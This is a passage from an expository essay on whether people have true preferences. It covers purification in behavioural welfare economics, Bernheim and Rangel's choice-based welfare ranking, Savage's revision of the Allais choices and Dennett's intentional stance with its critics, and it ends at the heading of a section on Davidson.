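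Purification works well when everyone agrees which option is better. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that an economist can reasonably call this a mistake, since people would rather pay less for the same thing. The mistake is harder to identify in an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. Students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money typically valued the mug at $3.12, but students who already had the mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up. Already having a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

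Better data would not necessarily help the cafeteria director. Suppose Joe would pay up to 80p extra for fruit when the fruit is at the front, and up to 40p extra for cake when the cake is at the front. If a place at the front adds the same amount to the appeal of either food, it adds 60p, and Joe really prefers fruit by 20p. But perhaps fruit gains more from a good position than cake does. If the front adds £1 to the appeal of fruit and only 20p to that of cake, the same payments imply that he really prefers cake by 20p. (A theorem about splitting behaviour into what people want and how they act on it makes this problem general.)

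Even a complete and accurate model of what people choose may not settle what they prefer. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) imagines a model that gives every option two scores, *u* and *s*. It predicts that people choose the option with the highest *s* among those whose *u* passes some threshold. One economist thinks *u* measures how much people value an option and *s* how noticeable it is, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Another thinks the reverse, so people take the option they value most among those they notice. A third thinks both scores are preferences, which people struggle to reconcile. All three predict the same choices. Asking people how satisfied they are might help decide between them, but Bernheim expects satisfaction to rise with both scores, because attractive options tend to be more noticeable.

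### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on an implausible picture of the mind, in which each person has an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell can give the agent poor information, miscalculate or fail to carry out the agent's decisions. Economists have described the shell in detail, but they have not explained how the agent forms its preferences. They assume that the preferences left after removing the errors will rank every pair of options and won't change when someone rearranges the food.

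To test this assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. SuperReasoner knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't work out from this how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If his values don't determine that either, he has no ranking of cake and fruit. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and he could act on it without breaking any rule of good reasoning. The position of the food could then affect his choice just as it affects Joe's, even though there is no error to remove.

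A defender of purification might say that a fully rational person has to rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to fill the gap by making up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily. But the director wanted to know what Joe already prefers, and it is a stretch to say that Joe already had a ranking that SuperReasoner made up.

Kahneman and others distinguish a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, reflective System 2. Infante and colleagues doubt that System 2 is an inner agent whose preferences are the person's true ones. It evolved later and seems to help when System 1 gets into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own. They also cite Kahneman's point that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

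This criticism is strong against the assumption that people have a true preference between every two options, but much weaker against true preferences in general. Suppose Joe has a nut allergy and takes a slice of walnut cake because he didn't read the label. SuperReasoner would refuse the cake wherever it was placed. We can say that Joe made a mistake without assuming an inner agent with a complete ranking.

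### What Savage did when he corrected himself

The statistician Leonard Savage described correcting a mistake of his own, in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, which pays these prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
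| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

You choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Many people prefer gamble 1, because it makes them rich for certain, and gamble 4, because its chance of winning is almost as good as gamble 3's and its prize is much bigger. Savage had these preferences at first, although they violate his own theory of rational choice. To see why, let the value of winning nothing be 0, the value of $500,000 be *a* and the value of $2,500,000 be *b*. According to expected utility theory, someone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 must have

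a > 0.10b + 0.89a, and therefore 0.11a > 0.10b

but someone who prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3 must have

0.10b > 0.11a

No values of *a* and *b* satisfy both.

Savage had first seen the gambles as lists of probabilities. When he set them out as lottery tickets, he noticed that the two gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. He concluded that those tickets couldn't matter to his choices, and that both choices came down to whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would rather keep the gift, so he still preferred gamble 1, but he changed his mind about gamble 4 and wrote that he had corrected an error.

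Calling this a correction assumes that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant. That is an axiom of Savage's theory, but someone who values certainty for its own sake can reject it, because those tickets are what make gamble 1 certain. Calling it a correction also assumes that Savage's answer about the gift should take priority over his earlier answers. He could instead have started from his preference for gamble 4, used the same axiom to conclude that he should swap the gift for the gamble, and decided that his mistake was to prefer gamble 1. His preferences would have been just as consistent that way.

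Infante and colleagues point out that the question about the gift added a third inclination to the two Savage already had. He seems to have relied on it because he felt surer of it, and he acknowledged that such cases call for reflection because deduction rarely settles them. A realist could reply that his confidence may have been evidence of what he had preferred all along, but the new description of the gambles could also have produced it, and Savage admitted that his first preferences still attracted him. His case does show that someone who accepts the axioms can arrive at preferences that satisfy them.

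The method that Bleichrodt and his co-authors propose for doctors would treat most people's choices in the Allais problem as errors about probability. The step from a 99% chance to certainty feels bigger than the step from 10% to 11%, and the method's formula removes that difference. But the experimenter tells people the probabilities, and they could presumably repeat them correctly. They choose *as if* they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but that is no reason to think they actually have such beliefs.

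### Purification without an inner agent

Hausman agrees that nobody has an inner rational agent, but he denies that purification needs one. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each binge afterwards. Hausman thinks that if she takes cake over fruit, we can tell from the rest of her psychology that she would prefer fruit if she were rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse behavioural welfare economics, but argued that his response implicitly brings back the inner rational agent.

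Hausman's example is persuasive because nearly all the evidence about the woman points the same way. The evidence about Ines conflicts, so anyone purifying her preferences would first have to decide whether her judgement counts for more than her enjoyment.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality means forming attitudes by the right process, such as sound deliberation. Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together, such as preferences that don't go round in a circle. If purified preferences are the ones a person would have if her attitudes fitted together, economists don't need to find a hidden process that produces them, and they avoid the charge of bad psychology. But Savage could have made his preferences fit together in at least two ways, so we can't tell from structural rationality alone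 which preferences were his.

Infante and colleagues offer economists a more modest way to keep their formulas, which they call regularisation. A model of unemployment may assign every job seeker one home, although some people have two and others have none. Economists who use the model have to classify these people somehow, but nobody thinks the classification reveals where they truly live. Similarly, a doctor could adjust a patient's survey answers to fit expected utility theory without believing that the adjusted preferences were in the patient's mind. She would have a usable guide to treatment, but she could no longer justify it as what the patient really wanted.

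### Mistakes without true preferences

Bernheim abandons the idea of true preferences but still holds that people make mistakes. He agrees with the psychologists who think people construct their overall rankings when they have to choose or answer a question.

If a mistake is a choice that goes against a true preference, and a true preference is what someone reveals when she isn't making a mistake, economists can't identify either without already knowing the other. Bernheim therefore defines mistakes in terms of what people understand. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box over a red one because she misremembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and the red box contains apples. She has misunderstood her options, but she has made a mistake only if she would have picked the red box had she known what each contained. Bernheim gives the example of American visitors to London who look left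 and step in front of a bus. We can call this a mistake because they thought the road was clear and would have waited if they had seen the bus.

On this definition, Joe makes no mistake in the cafeteria if he knows exactly what he is eating. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, which concern things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, which concern the means to those things. He argues that behavioural economics has discredited some indirect judgements, such as Norma's judgement about the boxes, but has given us no reason to overrule direct ones. An economist who thinks Joe cares too much about cake merely disagrees with him about how to live.

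*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers Robert Sugden's criticisms of the field. Sugden nonetheless counts Bernheim as an ally in rejecting the idea of an inner rational agent. Sugden hypothesizes that context affects what people think matters in life as well as what they think the facts are. If so, someone could understand everything about cake and fruit and still judge them differently at different counters.

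### Ranking only what the choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a ranking that economists can use even when choices conflict. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is any feature of the situation, such as the order of the food, that may affect the choice but that a planner choosing on the person's behalf would ignore. C(X, d) is the set of options the person would be willing to choose in that situation, and G is the set of situations whose choices the economist has decided to respect. Then x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, when the person never chooses y while x is available:

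x P* y if and only if, for every (X, d) in G with both x and y in X, y is not in C(X, d)

Suppose a cafeteria sells apples, buns and cakes. On any day it may offer two of them or all three, with either the healthiest or the sweetest item at the front, which makes eight possible situations. Four customers each take the healthiest item when it is at the front. The table shows what each takes when the sweetest item is at the front, and any ranking of the items that P* then gives, based on choices in all eight situations.

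| | Apple or bun | Apple or cake | Bun or cake | All three | What P* ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | apple | apple | bun | apple | apple over bun, apple over cake, bun over cake |
| Ben | apple | apple | cake | apple | apple over bun, apple over cake |
| Cara | apple | cake | cake | cake | apple over bun |
| Joe | bun | cake | cake | cake | nothing |

Ana ignores the arrangement, so P* gives her an ordinary complete ranking. Ben sometimes takes a bun over a cake and sometimes the reverse, so P* leaves that pair unranked. Cara switches between apples and cakes but never takes a bun when she could have an apple, so P* ranks apples above buns but leaves apples and cakes unranked. Joe always takes whatever is at the front, so P* ranks none of his pairs. P* therefore gives the director no help with Joe, the customer whose behaviour raised the problem.

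She could get an answer by removing some situations from G. P* ranks apples first, buns second and cakes last if she ignores what Joe does when the sweetest item is at the front, and the reverse if she ignores the other four situations. Bernheim would let her ignore a choice only if she had evidence that Joe had misunderstood his options. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar problem with people who choose one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some economists trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, but others could say that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and the choices alone can't show who is right.

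P* never ranks options in a circle, provided that G includes every finite set of options and the person would choose something in each situation. Suppose someone takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, but takes a when all three are available. P* ranks a over b and b over c, but not c over a, because she took a when c was also available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most informative ranking that never places an option above one the person was willing to choose from the same set. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* takes the main division in the field to be between economists who infer true preferences by requiring them to be independent of context and those who infer them by deferring to consumers.

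When options have prices, P* often gives a range of values. If the same person valued a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, and neither valuation rested on a misunderstanding, then owning the mug would be worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her. Such a range can be too wide to be useful. But in a study of default contributions to American workplace pensions, Bernheim and his colleagues found surprisingly little ambiguity about which default was best, even though workers' choices seemed to conflict badly.

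Interpretivists could use P* in a way that Bernheim and Rangel did not intend. If a person's choices are consistent under each arrangement of the counter, and every set of options appears under every arrangement, then P* ranks one option over another exactly when her choices rank them that way under every arrangement. An interpretivist could treat the ranking under each arrangement as a rival interpretation of Cara, and say that she definitely prefers apples to buns because the interpretations agree about that. But where P* ranks neither apples nor cakes above the other, Cara may still have a preference between them that the arrangement of the counter sometimes masks. Bernheim and Rangel don't need to decide whether she does, because they define welfare in terms of choices and make no claim about the objectives behind them.

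### Who needs a fact behind the choices?

Whether Joe has a true preference depends partly on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still dispute whether economists mean the everyday mental state by "preference" or a technical concept of their own.

Hausman defends a mental account of preference. He says Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them. He calls this a total comparative evaluation, and it can differ from what people ordinarily call a preference. Suppose Jill would enjoy wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Most people could say she preferred the wine, but in Hausman's sense she preferred the water, because her promise was one of the things she considered.

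In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo traces the two senses to two kinds of desire. Jill is attracted to the wine, but she desires to keep her promise only in the sense that she is disposed to keep it, as people go to the dentist without enthusiasm. So some apparent conflicts between what people prefer and what they choose don't have to involve a mistake. If Ines skipped a cigarette only because she had promised to, she would have preferred to smoke in one sense and preferred not to in the other.

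Hausman's account makes him a realist about Jill's preference, since she has thought the matter over and reached a view. His position is less clear on people who haven't thought it over, because his definition could mean either that they have no preference yet or that they already prefer whatever they would rank higher after thinking. On both readings, he allows that sound reasoning may fail to rank some pairs of options, so he can say that Joe has no preference between cake and fruit. He also denies that satisfying people's preferences is what makes them better off. He thinks preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and that biased preferences are poor evidence.

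In *What Preferences Really Are*, Erik Angner rejects Hausman's account and argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preferences. Angner thinks Hausman has described a useful model of the theory, but that economists needn't adopt it as the meaning of "preference". On this view, economists can use a theory of preferences to predict what Joe will take without first deciding whether Joe has made a total evaluation of cake and fruit.

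Guala's view that preferences are dispositions with various underlying causes implies that there are facts behind choices. Joe is disposed to take cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front, and an observer could be wrong about either disposition. But these dispositions may be all there is to find. Anyone who thinks one of them expresses Joe's true preference and the other a bias needs a further reason.

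The revealed preference theory that Thoma defends assumes less. It requires facts about what people choose and, on Thoma's version, about how they understand their options, but not a hidden ranking that explains why their choices conflict. In *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021), Thoma also considers Sugden's criticism of latent preferences powerful. According to Sugden, however, Thoma thinks the criticism has force only on certain interpretations of latent preferences, such as the view that they are psychological states people already have.

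Economists who say that purification recovers what people really prefer are therefore the ones who most need a hidden fact about preference. Other realists can accept much of the case against these economists, because they can say that Joe has no ranking of cake and fruit.

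## How does Dennett's intentional stance decide what a person wants?

For Daniel Dennett, what a person wants is an objective fact. Ines wants whatever an observer would have to attribute to her to predict her behavior best. This fact need not be hidden, whereas economists who look for a true preference beneath Joe's choices think his mistakes obscure it. Dennett worked out his view in *True Believers*, mainly for beliefs, but he also gave rules for desires.

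### Three ways to predict

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how you could predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. You could take the physical stance and calculate them from the physical state of its parts and the laws of nature. A cook takes this stance when she predicts what will happen to a pan left on the stove. If you know the computer's program, you could instead take the design stance, working through the program's instructions and assuming that the machine will carry them out. Most people take the design stance towards an alarm clock, expecting it to ring at the time they set even if they don't know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This works only while the clock does what its makers intended. To predict what it would do when full of liquid helium, you would have to return to the physical stance.

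A good chess computer is too complicated for either method. You can predict its moves better by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as an opponent that is trying to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make the most sensible move it can. You can seldom predict the exact move this way, but you can ignore most of the legal ones, because usually only a few are sensible.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that it is useful to treat a computer as if it had beliefs and desires. In *True Believers* he went further and held that a person has a belief if and only if the most predictive interpretation of that person includes it, which led Byrne to count him as an interpretivist. Applied to desire, this view means that Ines wants to stop smoking if and only if the most predictive interpretation of her includes that desire.

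### How the method assigns wants

To find that interpretation, an observer first treats Ines as a rational agent, then works out what she ought to believe, given where she is and what she has seen, and what she ought to want. Finally, the observer predicts that she will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a person all the truths that matter to her and that her experience has made available. Someone in a crowded room could count the people wearing glasses, but she won't know the number unless it interests her. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. A drinker may believe there is a snake on the next barstool because he believes, correctly, that he seems to see one.

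The observer starts by attributing desires for survival, comfort, food, entertainment, procreation and the absence of pain, which nobody needs a further reason to want. The observer then adds desires for whatever the person thinks is good for her and whatever she thinks is the best means to something she already wants. A strange or harmful desire needs a special explanation, as a false belief does.

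What people say complicates this. Without language, nobody could show a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But putting a desire into words also forces people to be more specific than the desire is, as if a waiter answered an order for baked beans by asking how many. Dennett adds that once people have named something specific, they have an interest in getting exactly that, because they want to keep to their word. Students in the pricing experiments similarly stood by their first answers. Ines gives good evidence of a desire when she tells her friends that she wants to stop, but the desire may have been vaguer before she told them.

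The observer starts by assuming that the person is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate when necessary. According to Dennett, when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or cared about different things, and only then question her rationality. So before calling Ines weak-willed, an observer has some initial reason to think that she values smoking more than she admits.

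### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett doesn't count an object as having beliefs and desires if the intentional stance gives us no predictions about it that we didn't already have. Otherwise any object would qualify. For example, someone could say that the lectern in Dennett's lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We could then correctly predict that it will stay where it is, but we already knew that, and we chose the belief and desire to match.

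Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Perhaps we need the intentional stance only because we can't predict people's behavior from physics alone. Martians who could track every particle on Wall Street might predict the closing share prices days ahead without treating anyone as wanting anything. If we had wants only from the point of view of observers who couldn't do this, whether Ines wanted a cigarette would depend on how clever her observer was.

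Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They would still overlook a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, by this broker or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

In another of his examples, a Martian and an Earthling overhear a woman on the telephone. She asks her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, to buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. To reach the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate an enormous number of physical events, including the braking that prevents a crash at a junction five miles away. The Earthling's success would look like magic to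 the Martian.

A Martian would still miss something even if he also calculated what the market would do after each of the broker's other possible movements. He would have an endless list of movements that have the same effect, but he could not say what they have in common, which is that each is a way of ordering the shares.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns this point into a test for when we are entitled to talk about wants. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we gain nothing by saying that it wants food. But suppose an animal runs, swims, climbs or kills in response to various sights and smells, and these episodes share only a tendency to get it food. Saying that it wants food then brings together facts that a physiologist would have to explain separately.

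A thermostat fails Bennett's test, but Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs because he thinks it differs from us only in degree. Bennett and Dennett would agree about Ines, who walks to the shop, borrows from a colleague and searches her coat pockets. These actions are alike in that each might get her a cigarette.

### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* explains more exactly what the Martians would miss. Dennett presents six pictures, each with 900 black or white dots. A program made each picture by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to produce five black bars, then reversing some of the dots at random. You could send someone an exact copy by listing every dot, which would take 900 bits, or by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone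 can think of it.

A standard formula from information theory gives the possible saving. If a fraction *n* of the dots break the rule, an efficient list of exceptions takes about

900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)] bits

plus a few more to state the rule. For the levels of noise in the six pictures, this comes to:

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
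| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50% noise, the rule no longer shortens the description of the picture, and Dennett doubts that the picture contains a pattern, even though the same program produced it. He would presumably also doubt that Ines had a desire that made no difference to anything she did or would do.

Patterns can be real even in a world where nothing is hidden. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every cell on a grid is either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule is enough to predict the whole future of the grid. A large enough grid could contain a working computer that plays chess. Dennett points out that someone who recognised the chess player could often guess its next move in her head, whereas someone who used only the rule would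 have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

According to Dennett's mild realism, beliefs and desires are real in the way these patterns are. Astrologers also see patterns in people's lives, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them. He contrasts his view with the "industrial-strength" realism of Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs and desires would be real only if the same pattern also existed, more clearly, among structures in the brain. Dennett thinks that many small processes could together produce orderly behaviour even if none of them had the same order.

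### Two observers who both make money

In Dennett's next example, Jones and Brown bet on how a series of dots will continue. Jones relies on the black and white bars and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found more regularity in what Jones treats as noise. He is wrong only 5% of the time, but his pattern is much harder to calculate. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if it were an illusion.

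Suppose Jones and Brown win or lose a dollar on each bet and Jones is wrong 33% of the time. Jones will make an average of 34 cents a bet and Brown 90 cents. But if Brown takes three times as long over each calculation, Jones will make $1.02 for every 90 cents that Brown makes.

Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, and they don't conflict, because Brown's adds detail to Jones's. But the example shows that "best interpretation" is ambiguous. An observer can gain accuracy by giving up simplicity, and the data don't determine how much simplicity a gain in accuracy is worth. A realist could fairly reply that this tradeoff is about convenience, and that Brown's description is closer to the truth.

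Dennett therefore turns to a case of real conflict, in which Brown and Jones have rival interpretations of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett denies that her suicide would show that Brown understood her better, even though that seems obvious. Brown has made mistakes too, such as misjudging whether Ella would order steak or lobster, and put them down to noise. Jones can explain the failed prediction about her suicide in the same way. Each may continue to be right sometimes when the other is wrong, with nothing in the record to help either of them improve. Dennett holds that, in that case, no deeper fact determines which interpretation describes what Ella really believed.

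A close look at the moments before her death would have supported Brown's interpretation. Dennett accepts this but says that anyone who looked so closely would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. It is still hard to accept that failing to predict a suicide counts for no more than getting a prediction about lobster wrong. Interpreters could give extra weight to the predictions that matter most, but then which interpretation was better would depend on what mattered to the interpreters.

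Dennett doesn't think every interpretation can be saved by adding more explanations. Someone might claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and so didn't believe the gun was loaded. If they then need another story to explain why she made that mistake, their interpretation is simply wrong.

### Where Dennett finds no fact

Dennett thinks there is no fact about exactly what someone believes or wants when there is a tie like the one between Brown and Jones. He says the same about people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, because the rules of interpretation then give no clear and stable answer. He compares such people to a partly melted amplifier whose wiring diagram nobody can draw. A stronger realist would insist that they do have particular beliefs and desires, which his method fails to detect.

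Dennett limits this conclusion by holding that it is an objective matter whether there is a fact about what someone wants, and why there is or isn't one. Two cultures might attribute different desires to the same woman, but how well each interpretation predicts her behavior doesn't depend on what either culture thinks. An observer who says that two interpretations predict equally well can therefore be mistaken.

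In *True Believers*, Dennett also says that human beings are so complex that ties between radically different interpretations are practically negligible. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its workings hardly settle whether it has beliefs about heat. If it also had eyes that could recognise shivering people, knew enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and could shop for fuel, it would be useless for controlling a train. Each addition would leave fewer interpretations that fit. With enough complexity, only one interpretation remains in practice, though others are always possible in principle. Similarly, a codebreaker is less likely to find two unrelated solutions that both work for a long message than for a short one.

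This is a good reason to think that Ines's beliefs about cigarettes are not really about trains, but a weaker reason to expect a settled answer about whether she wants to stop. The rival interpretations already agree about what cigarettes are, where she buys them and what they do to her lungs. *Real Patterns* allows for ties between interpretations that agree on almost everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett as still holding in 2018 that there could always be "a tie for first", with no other evidence to break it.

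### What the method does with Ines

Suppose Ines's mother thinks that Ines wants to stop smoking but often gives in to cravings, and her tobacconist thinks that she wants to smoke and talks about stopping to please her friends. Over a few months, they each make 200 predictions about whether she will buy a packet, accept a cigarette at a party or turn up for her course. They are both right 150 times and both wrong 14 times. They disagree the other 36 times, and each is right in 18 of those cases. So each is right 84% of the time.

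The mother and the tobacconist may not be tied yet. If the tobacconist's 18 successes all came before ten in the morning, the mother could add that Ines's cravings are worst when she wakes up, and predict better than before. If Ines attends her course even when none of her friends will find out, the tobacconist has to explain why. He can say that she also wants to please the teacher, and then that she feels guilty about the fee, but each addition makes his interpretation less compact.

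What Ines would do matters too. If she would take the imaginary pill that ends her craving, the mother's interpretation becomes much stronger. The tobacconist might reply that Ines enjoys smoking only because she craves it, and would want to stop if the craving went away. That is reasonable, but it commits him to predictions about what she enjoys, which they can also test.

If their records stayed equal through every such test, and neither could find a way to improve, Dennett would say there was no fact about which of them was right. Much about what Ines wants would still be settled, because both interpretations include her desires to avoid cancer and to keep her friends. But if they were tied because the tobacconist had kept only a few months of careless notes, the evidence would underdetermine what she wanted, and there could still be a fact about it.

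### The boy who gives the wrong change

Stich (2011) argues in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that a theory built on ideal rationality can't describe the people we know. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich concludes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. But an ideally rational agent would never add up wrongly, so someone who treats the boy as ideally rational can't give this explanation.

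Stich gives a similar example about desire, close to Ines's case. Smith knows that a single taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives. He stares at a chocolate bar by the till, buys it and gobbles it down. Surely he wanted the chocolate, although it seems irrational to want it. If people had only the desires they ought to have, we couldn't say that he wanted it.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The stricter one is to keep the ideal of rationality and, when people depart from it too far, to stop interpreting them and take the design stance, as we sometimes do with the insane. This might be plausible if such departures were rare, and Dennett suggests that evolution has made us mostly rational. Stich answers that natural selection can also favour mistakes. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs about what is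 poisonous, but it may live longer. And we still think of the boy as having beliefs and desires even though he can't subtract.

In the other reply, observers start by assuming that a person is perfectly rational, then revise that assumption to allow for whatever failings they find. *True Believers* describes the method this way. The method works well for the boy, who knows what the coins are worth and wants to give the right change, but calculates badly. An observer who recognizes this will also predict his next mistake better. Smith's desire for chocolate needs only the special explanation that Dennett requires for harmful desires, and one isn't hard to find.

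Stich prefers this second reply but asks why we need the ideal at all. He doubts that anyone knows what a creature ought to want, such as whether a man or a frog should want to father as many children as possible. He thinks we interpret people by comparing them with ourselves. We understand bad arithmetic because we do it too, and we fail to understand people only when they are irrational in a way we can't imagine being.

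Stich's doubt applies more strongly to desires than to arithmetic. Everyone agrees on the right change from a quarter, but not on how much Ines ought to care about her health in 20 years compared with her comfort this morning. An observer who expects her to care a great deal about her future health will see weakness of will when she smokes, while one who expects her to care less will think she just likes cigarettes. Dennett can say that prediction will show which observer is right, but only if the two make different predictions. Economists faced the same difficulty when they tried to separate Joe's preferences from his mistakes.

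### Behaviour like ours, insides unlike ours

Dennett described two robots that behave just like a woman called Mary. According to Stich, one goes through the same internal steps as Mary, while the other reaches the same results by a quite different method. An observer could predict what all three will do by attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to them, so Dennett attributes these to all three. His critics have looked for a robot whose insides are so unlike ours that this seems absurd.

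Ned Block imagined a machine that can converse sensibly with anyone for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed and printed so far, and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking. If its replies consistently state that it would rather talk about football than opera, an observer can use this to predict its next reply. But few people would conclude that it wants to talk about football.

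Dennett's defenders can point out that nobody could build such a machine. If the other person had only ten sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of 50 turns could go in 10⁵⁰ ways, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett makes the more general point in *True Believers*, without discussing Block, that giving a system 10% more inputs or words to deal with tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain is small and fast, so it must rely on compact, general principles rather than a giant list.

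This makes it reasonable to infer from someone's behaviour that she doesn't work by lookup table. But it doesn't answer Block's objection if Dennett is defining what it is to want something, because a counterexample can refute a definition even if nobody could build the thing it describes.

Bennett's account suggests a bolder reply. He allows that an animal's food-seeking might in theory consist of a fixed set of responses, each linking one stimulus to one movement. We could still explain and predict its behavior by its desire for food, provided that it has those responses because they get it food. On this view, how the responses came about matters more than the fact that they form a list. Someone who accepts this about animals has less reason to reject it for Block's machine, whose programmers chose every line because it made sense. But many people will find this harder to believe than the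 claim that wants depend on internal workings.

Christopher Peacocke's example raises the same problem with a human body that has no brain in its skull and is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer uses a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given any history and present stimulation. Peacocke says the body has no beliefs or desires and is just a marionette. Byrne thinks this is debatable, and suspects that the Martian setting and the distance mislead us. If someone shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the skull, our considered opinion of the body's mental life ought to stay the same.

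Dennett seems to have found such cases troubling. Stich quotes him admitting that we would have to think again if some apparent people turned out to be puppets under Martian control. Stich asks why, since an observer could still predict what the puppets do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. One possible answer is that the Martians have plans of their own. If they wanted a puppet to stop smoking tomorrow, it would stop, whatever its past behaviour suggested, so an observer would predict better by attributing the desires to the Martians. This answer wouldn't apply to Peacocke's computer, which only follows its list. Anyone who still thinks that the body it controls wants nothing has a reason to include inner states among the base facts, as Lewis does.

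### Who interprets the interpreter?

If Ines counts as wanting to stop smoking because an interpreter would say she does, the interpreter must have beliefs about her. On the same theory, the interpreter has those beliefs only because a second interpreter would attribute them, and the second needs a third. A similar regress threatens anyone who says that the body in Peacocke's example lacks a mind because thinking Martians control it. As Byrne points out, the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, and the Venusians puppets of Plutonians.

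Byrne avoids the first regress by making interpretivism more modest. In his formulation, the Ideal Interpreter's verdicts always match what people believe, but they don't make it true that people believe it. This version isn't circular, but an interpretivist who accepts it can no longer tell a realist what makes it true that Ines wants to stop.

Dennett has a better reply, because his account doesn't need an actual interpreter. He says we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Where there are intelligent beings, the patterns exist whether or not anyone looks for them. Ines's wants depend on the fact that a certain description of her would be compact and accurate, which can be true even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

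This also helps with a case Byrne uses against theories that need an interpreter. Someone with extraordinary senses rightly believes that nobody is interpreting him, but he would notice anyone who tried and change his mind. So no interpreter could discover his belief, but it could still be part of the pattern in what he does and would do. Bennett thinks Dennett should drop the word "stance" because it makes him sound less of a realist than he is.

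When two patterns tie, however, Dennett says the observer chooses between them on practical grounds. Those grounds include the observer's own wants, which might also be partly unsettled. This doesn't restart the regress, because the observer's choice doesn't change anything about the person. Ines's mother may prefer her interpretation because it gives her hope, and the tobacconist may prefer his because it is good for business, but neither preference affects how well the two interpretations predict what Ines will do.

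## How does Davidson's theory read desires off choices and speech?

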